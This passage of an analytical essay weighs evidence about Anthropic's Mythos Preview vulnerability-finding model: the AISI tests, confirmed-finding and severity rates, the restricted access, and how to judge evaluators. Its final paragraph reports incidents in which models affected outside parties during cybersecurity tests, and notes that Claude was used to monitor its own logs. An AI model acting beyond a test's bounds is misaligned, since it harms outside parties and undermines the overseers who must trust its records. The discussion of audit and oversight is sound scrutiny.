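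In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Simon Willison (2026) read AISI's April report as support for Anthropic's claim that the model was exceptionally good at identifying vulnerabilities. That reading goes somewhat further than the tests support, because AISI showed that the model could find its way through networks built to be vulnerable, not that it could find thousands of unknown flaws in software that experts have examined for years.

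### The count held up better than the severity ratings

Anthropic published its promised update on May 22, well within the 90 days. Mythos Preview had by then reported 6,202 vulnerabilities in open-source software (software whose code anyone can read) that it rated high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of them. They found that 1,587 were real (90.6%) and that 1,094 really were high or critical (62.4%). Anthropic extrapolated from this to the whole set:

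6,202 × 0.624 ≈ 3,870

This estimate assumes that the unchecked reports were as good as the checked ones. Without that assumption, the true number could have been anywhere from 1,094 (if every unchecked report was wrong or exaggerated) to 5,544 (if every one was right). At the lower figure, the model would still have found a great many serious flaws, but not "thousands".

Reviewers agreed that only 69% of the flaws they confirmed as real in May were high or critical, which makes April's 89% look less impressive. The comparison isn't exact, because the two samples may have contained different mixtures of flaws. But a reader who took the 89% to mean that the model's ratings were nearly always right would have been misled.

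The software's maintainers were even more sceptical. Patrick Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's severity ratings with the maintainers' in Anthropic's public ledger of findings after almost five months. Of the flaws with both ratings, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers may be tempted to play down flaws in their own work, but they know best whether an attacker could reach the flawed code. Garrity also has an interest in the subject, because he works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. However, anyone can check his figures against the ledger.

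Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard gave 421 flaws as patched, while its ledger listed only 202 as fixed. His reason for doubting Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of the checked findings were real is weaker. He argues that the ledger contained more withdrawn or duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones, but most of the unfixed flaws were still awaiting a fix, so they don't count as false. The 245 withdrawn findings were 9% of the 2,736 in the ledger, which is about the share one would expect if 91.4% were real. That doesn't confirm the claim, since Anthropic may have withdrawn findings for reasons other than their being false.

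In the latest totals on the same dashboard, from November 2, Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 candidate findings from Mythos Preview and other Claude models. A "candidate" is anything a model suspected, before any checking. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%, so the models have found thousands of real flaws. But the totals cover every level of severity and include work by several models over many months, so they can't confirm what Mythos Preview alone had found by April 7. The 94.2% also includes flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*.

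Most of the candidate bugs remain unchecked. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that, as of May 22, nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed 21,119 of the 23,019 candidates. Maintainers had received 1,596 reports and fixed 97 of the flaws, or 6%. By November they had received 5,087 and fixed 629, or 12%. Writing about the May update in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier called the low number of fixes "weird". Anthropic's explanation is that many maintainers are overworked and that some had asked it to slow down. This is plausible, since many maintainers are volunteers, and slow fixes are poor evidence that the reported flaws aren't real.

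### Was it unique, and was the restriction justified?

Mythos Preview's abilities were not unique for long, and may never have been. GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's 32-step attack by May. The security company Aisle said that smaller, public models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw that somebody else has found may be much easier than discovering it. Tenable, another security company, ran Mythos Preview on its own code for more than 30 days and concluded that the software built around a model was a more lasting asset than the model itself. Tenable still needed senior researchers to judge which findings were real.

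In his post about the May update, Schneier says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. In April he had written only that it was unclear how much of an advance Mythos was. He gives no new evidence for the stronger claim, and Epoch AI's review a little later still found the question unresolved. Anthropic had said in April that such abilities would soon spread, so critics who replied that the model wasn't unique were partly refuting the headlines rather than the company. They had a better case against the word "leap", at least for finding flaws.

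Evidence alone can't settle whether the restriction was justified, because that also depends on how one weighs the people it protected against those it left waiting. The strongest argument for it is that the model was much better than its predecessors at building attacks. Anthropic also said in May that no company, including itself, yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. Epoch AI thinks wide release would probably have forced everyone to fix flaws much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks.

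Sceptics reply that OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, which scored about as well as Mythos Preview on several tests, and no catastrophe followed. The lack of a catastrophe is some evidence against the most alarming predictions. It is weaker evidence against the restriction, because Epoch AI found GPT-5.5 clearly behind the version of Mythos Preview that partners had. It also does not prove that the restriction prevented anything.

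The head start also helped some people much more than others. Mozilla could fix its own browser within weeks, but by November open-source projects had fixed only about an eighth of the flaws reported to them. Schneier and Lie had warned in April that early access was concentrated among the largest makers of widely used software. They wanted specialists in fields such as medical devices to have access too, because an attacker who knew such a field could use the model on systems that Anthropic's engineers don't know well enough to check. By October Anthropic had switched to letting security professionals apply for one of three levels of access. On balance a temporary restriction looks reasonable, even if Schneier is right that a company shouldn't make such decisions alone.

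### What individual vigilance could not do

Readers who compared the headlines with Anthropic's announcement in April would not have learned the false-positive rate. More readers making the comparison would not have helped, because they would all have been checking the same document. So having readers check claims individually works poorly across a whole population, at least when one company holds the evidence. Someone has to get access, run tests and publish the results for everyone to use.

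Sperber and colleagues suggest that when vigilant people deal with each other, they are likely to create social mechanisms of vigilance in addition to the psychological ones. Peer review and courts are familiar examples, and AISI is a newer one. With AISI, the public no longer has to judge Mythos Preview directly. It can judge AISI instead, which is much easier because AISI tests many companies' models and builds up a record.

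### What to ask about an evaluator

A non-expert can start by asking who pays each checker. AISI is part of the British government and sells no AI models, so it gains less than Anthropic from an impressive result, though a government may have other interests, such as good relations with AI companies or support for its own security policies. The six firms that review Claude's findings work for Anthropic. That doesn't make them dishonest, but it is a reason to give extra weight to the maintainers, who don't work for the company.

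AISI could test Mythos Preview before the public because Anthropic gave it access. An evaluator that depends on a company for access might hesitate to embarrass it, even without a threat. Khlaaf's complaint still applies, because experts Anthropic hadn't chosen couldn't check AISI's results on the same model.

A listener should also ask what the evaluator tested. AISI tested a particular version of Mythos Preview on networks without defenders. It reported these limits itself, which is a good sign. A company that quotes only the 73% leaves out these limits, which are part of the finding.

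The most important question is whether the evaluator may publish bad news. AISI reported that the model failed one of its simulations and that AISI's tests lacked normal defences. METR, by contrast, needed OpenAI's approval for its post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some arithmetic shows what can go wrong. Suppose an honest evaluator passes a safe model 90% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 4.5. Now suppose the company hires three such evaluators, who make their mistakes independently, and publishes a report only if it is favourable. The chance of at least one pass is

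safe model: 1 − 0.1³ ≈ 99.9%

unsafe model: 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 48.8%

The ratio falls to about 2 even though all three evaluators did honest work. So a listener should ask whether anyone else tested the model and what happened to the results.

### Who checks the auditors?

Companies and governments can make outside checks less dependent on goodwill. An evaluator embedded in a company can see records that an outside tester would never get, but may also come to share the developers' outlook. States can legislate for audits, as Illinois did in 2026. Schneier and Lie want internationally coordinated audits and a law requiring companies to publish overall figures such as false-alarm rates. Such a law would have given Khlaaf an answer to her question in April.

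Auditors make mistakes too. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which its models affected outside parties during cybersecurity tests. One outside partner had built all the tests involved and told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for similar cases and found none as serious. It used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, so it relied on its own product to check for that product's misbehaviour. An outside evaluator could at least check a random sample of those records for anything Claude missed, though there may be no other practical way to read all 9.2 million.
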